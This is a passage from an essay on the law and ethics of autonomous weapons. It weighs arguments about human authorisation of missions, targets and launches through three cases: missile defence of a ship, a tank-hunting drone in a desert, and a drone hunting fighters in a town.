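The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a different view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). According to Sari, the ICRC thinks humans must make the legal judgements themselves. Because they cannot do so after activating the weapon, they must assess every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and period in which it will be active. Sari replies that people cannot classify an object that nobody has found yet. If the law reserved that task for humans,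 every weapon that selects its own targets would be unlawful, and the ICRC does not claim that.

The Committee could answer that people can sometimes check a whole group of targets in advance. If a crew knows that every radar of a certain type in an area belongs to the enemy, it has in effect checked whichever one the drone finds. This fits the limits the Committee wants on targets, area and duration.

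However, it works only while the crew's information remains correct, and it would make searching for unknown targets hard to justify. Sari notes that the Committee's 1973 commentary on the draft article treated having no information about a target's existence or whereabouts as a bar to attack. The Committee says an attack begins at activation, although a Harpy's users might argue that it begins only when the drone finds a radar.

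A weapon's users must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Sari argues that nobody can fully judge this until the weapon has found its target. Suppose it finds a rocket launcher beside a block of flats. It could send the information to a human, do the weighing itself, or break off the attack because civilians may be nearby. Almost everyone agrees that current AI cannot weigh the harm against the gain. Breaking off is much simpler, but it would make the weapon far less useful, and an enemy could protect a launcher by parking it near a house.

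Overall, the law supports having a human authorise each mission, with limits that let people foresee what the weapon will hit. It also supports having a human authorise each target when somebody must weigh civilian lives against military gain.

### Escalation at machine speed

Having a human choose every target may not prevent escalation, because a machine could start a war by destroying the ship that people had told it to watch.

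Autonomous weapons can react to one another within seconds, while leaders may need minutes or hours to learn what has happened and contact the other side. If both sides let their weapons return fire without human approval, one mistaken shot could start a battle before either leader hears about it. For example, if each side's weapons took two seconds to return fire and an admiral needed ten minutes to reach a minister, the two sides could fire 300 shots between them in that time.

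The ICRC (2021) lists escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons, but the evidence is thin. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes the best-known wargame, set in a future East Asian crisis in which autonomous weapons were common. It concluded that the speed of these weapons had led to inadvertent escalation. Players had also changed their weapons' level of autonomy to show resolve, which suggests that leaders might loosen their control just when they most need it. The game shows how such a crisis might develop, but a single game can't establish how likely it is.

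One objection is that people also start unwanted fights when they are frightened, misread a radar screen or want revenge. Automatic defences might calm a crisis, because a leader whose ship has survived an attack is under less pressure to retaliate than one whose ship has sunk.

That is a good reason to let machines shoot down incoming missiles, but it does not justify letting them fire at the ship or base the missiles came from. The escalation argument therefore supports having a human authorise each launch against another country's forces or territory, especially before a war has begun. It is much weaker once two armies are fighting all day, because an attack on another tank is unlikely to change what either government does.

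### Speed and jammed links

A ship's crew may have too little time to approve each shot at incoming missiles, so requiring approval could lead to the loss of the ship. This is a convincing argument against requiring a human to authorise each target or launch in close defence. It does not apply to authorising each mission, which the captain can do hours earlier.

The need for speed is a much weaker argument against requiring approval when the attacker sets the pace. An army hunting tanks can usually wait 30 seconds for an answer. Sparrow predicts that the exception will spread anyway. He expects battles to become faster, and he thinks that once one country has weapons that need no oversight, every other country will have a strong incentive to build them. He may well be right, but his prediction only explains why armies will want to stop asking for approval, not whether they would be justified.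 It also gives rivals a reason to agree on a common rule before that happens.

Jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its operator, so people may have to approve an attack before the link fails. They can still approve an attack on a specific target, as operators in Ukraine do with drones that steer themselves for the last few seconds. Jamming prevents people from choosing the target only when the weapon has to search for one that nobody has found.

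Those may be the targets an army most wants to hit, such as missile launchers that hide and keep moving. Jamming is therefore a reason to authorise missions instead of targets in some cases. But a commander who relies on this argument has to accept that the attack will go ahead even if the situation changes, since nobody will be able to call it off.

### Fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended autonomous weapons, under certain conditions, because they might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Heyns reports the argument and takes it seriously, calling human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low". He describes a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter and may shoot out of fear. A robot has no life to protect, so it could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. If robots made fewer mistakes, more people would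 die under a rule that required soldiers to make these decisions.

This argument compares a machine with a frightened soldier but overlooks a person working with the machine. An operator watching through the robot's camera from somewhere safe need not fear for their life either, and can still decide whether to attack. Supporters of full autonomy can reply that the operator may defer to the machine, reject its correct identifications or lose contact with it. Experiments on deference give that reply some support, but armed forces have published too little about their weapons' errors for anyone to know which arrangement is best.

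Heyns adds that a more accurate machine could kill more people overall. Suppose soldiers would kill 70 of the 100 enemy fighters they could lawfully attack, and four civilians by mistake, while machines would kill 95 fighters and one civilian. The machines would save three civilians but kill 25 more fighters, including some whom the soldiers would have chosen to spare.

People sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully attack. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down. An autonomous fighter that always used as much force as the law allows would have attacked it. Heyns accepts that a ban on fully autonomous weapons might lead to deaths that the weapons would have prevented. He compares such a ban to the ban on torture, which he would keep even if torture could save lives in a particular case.

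The argument from accuracy supports whichever of the three requirements leads to the fewest wrongful deaths. It would favour human authorisation of each mission if machines proved more accurate on their own, and of each target if human approval reduced their mistakes.

### Mines, missiles and Wood's argument

Armies have used mines and homing missiles for decades without anybody approving each strike. If those weapons are acceptable, it may seem inconsistent to object to a drone that does much the same thing.

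However, the ICRC says that armed forces already using autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships generally do so where there are no civilians, and often under human supervision. It worries that they are loosening these conditions. There is also a precedent on the other side, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. Sparrow thinks these mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. Overall, the precedents support human authorisation of each mission only if similar conditions are kept.

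Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, gives the most detailed defence of weapons that nobody can supervise or recall after launch. He argues as follows:

1. Soldiers can have meaningful control over anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery without guiding each strike.
2. They control them by knowing the weapon's limits and by choosing where, when and against what to use it.
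3. They can control an autonomous weapon in the same ways.
4. The lack of live human oversight therefore does not make an autonomous weapon impermissible.

He calls the demand for human control over each attack a "ban in disguise" and points out that it would rule out many missile defences.

One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible officer would keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. The officer could also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, and might sensibly switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration. If the weapon still destroyed a bulldozer, Wood would say that the officer had controlled the weapon but not the outcome.

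But Wood's standard for control is low. He says that somebody who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though the act is reckless and criminal. An officer's control over a weapon therefore does not make its use acceptable. Wood agrees, and says that other moral and legal principles may rule out some weapons or uses. He answers one objection to autonomous weapons without making a general case for them, and he excludes weapons that learn during a mission.

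He also assumes that the people using the weapon are acting in good faith, and defends this by saying that no rule will restrain people who ignore all rules. But many well-meaning soldiers are tired or in a hurry. An officer in that state might draw the search area too large, and a second person who had to approve each target could catch the mistake.

Wood thinks such a second person can make things worse. He argues that somebody who sets careful limits for an autonomous weapon extends their own will through it, whereas somebody who defers to software's recommendations gives up their judgement to a machine. This is a fair criticism of nominal approval but a less fair comparison of the two kinds of system, since an officer might also accept a search area that software proposed for an autonomous weapon without checking it.

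Wood's argument supports human authorisation of each mission. How much that protects anybody depends on how narrow the mission is.

### A ship under missile attack

UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has catalogued scenarios in the air, on land and at sea to help governments consider the law on autonomous weapons. Three simpler cases are enough to compare the arguments here.

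In the first case, eight missiles are flying towards a frigate in the open sea. The captain has approved automatic fire at fast, low objects approaching from the direction of the threat.

The arguments for requiring a human to authorise each target are weak when the targets are incoming missiles. The captain knows what the defences are meant to shoot at and can fairly be held responsible for switching them on. Missiles carry no people, so the concern about dignity arises only if the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile. An incoming missile is clearly a military objective, and shooting it down is unlikely to escalate a conflict that the enemy has already started.

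Speed, on the other hand, is a nearly decisive reason not to require a human to authorise every shot when a ship is defending itself against missiles. The captain can reasonably authorise only the mission, not each shot, provided that the crew knows which friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby, can stop the firing, and switches off automatic fire when the threat has passed. If the ship could also fire back automatically at the vessel that launched the missiles, a human should authorise that launch, because the ship does not need to sink that vessel within seconds to survive the missiles already on their way.

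### Tanks in an empty desert

Suppose two countries are already at war, and an officer sends a drone to search ten square kilometres of desert for two hours and attack any tanks it finds. Aerial photographs from that morning show no houses, roads or farms.

Both sides have better arguments here than in the case of the ship. Tanks are military objectives, the officer can foresee what the drone will do, and armies already use anti-tank mines and missiles that search for their targets. The risk of jamming gives the army a good reason not to depend on a link to an operator. The need for speed is a poor reason to attack without an operator's approval, since the drone can usually circle while the operator looks at a picture.

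The case is harder for anybody who takes the dignity argument seriously, because a tank contains people. The drone can identify the vehicle without judging who the crew are or what they intend, but it still kills them. The crew may also be trying to surrender, and a weapon that recognises only engines and armour would not detect a white flag or people climbing out with their hands up.

Nearly everything else depends on whether the desert is empty. Suppose that civilian vehicles the drone could mistake for tanks cross the area at random times, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one will appear during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is 18% for two hours and about 5% for half an hour. Shortening the search from two hours to half an hour would therefore remove most of the risk, even with the same drone and software.

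Human authorisation of the mission can be enough in this case if the area is well known and the search is short. While the link is working, an operator should still approve each target, because this has few drawbacks and the operator might notice a surrender. Attacking without this approval is easier to defend when the enemy jams the link, but only if the officer would have been willing to send the drone without a link from the start. In peacetime, if the desert lay along a tense border, the danger of escalation would be a strong reason for senior leaders to authorise the launch itself.

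### People in a town

In the last case, an officer sends a drone to hunt armed fighters in a town where civilians still live.

Whether someone is a lawful target often depends on what they are doing and why. Heyns points out that a person with a gun might be a fighter, a police officer or a hunter, and that a fighter may be wounded or surrendering. The ICRC (2026) warns that weapons of this kind could kill wounded or surrendering soldiers and so violate the rule against giving "no quarter". Someone must also weigh the danger to people near the target, which can change within seconds.

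All the arguments for human authorisation of each target apply here. The officer cannot foresee whom the drone will kill, and the drone would select whom to kill using a description of what fighters look like. Knowing the town well that morning would not help the officer much, because people move around and pick things up.

The arguments against requiring a human to authorise every attack are weaker in a city than in the desert. Buildings may block the radio link, but that is a reason to call off the attack if a mistake would kill a child. The closest precedent, the anti-personnel mine, is a reason for stricter rules. A machine might one day make fewer mistakes than a soldier in a street, but nobody has published evidence that one can now. Speed matters if fighters are shooting at soldiers, though the soldiers can fire back themselves.

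A human should therefore authorise each target in the town, with enough time and information to refuse. The approval should also expire if the drone loses sight of the person, since it might find somebody else in similar clothes. As Sari notes, Norway's military manual already requires forces to identify a person again after losing sight of them.

The ICRC would go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The machine Heyns describes, which enters a building to attack one known commander, might be a worthwhile exception because a human has chosen the person. But Heyns thinks an army may have to give up such a weapon if the risk of misuse is high. The same machine could search a whole town for anyone who resembles a fighter, and its users might only need to change the target profile and the search area.
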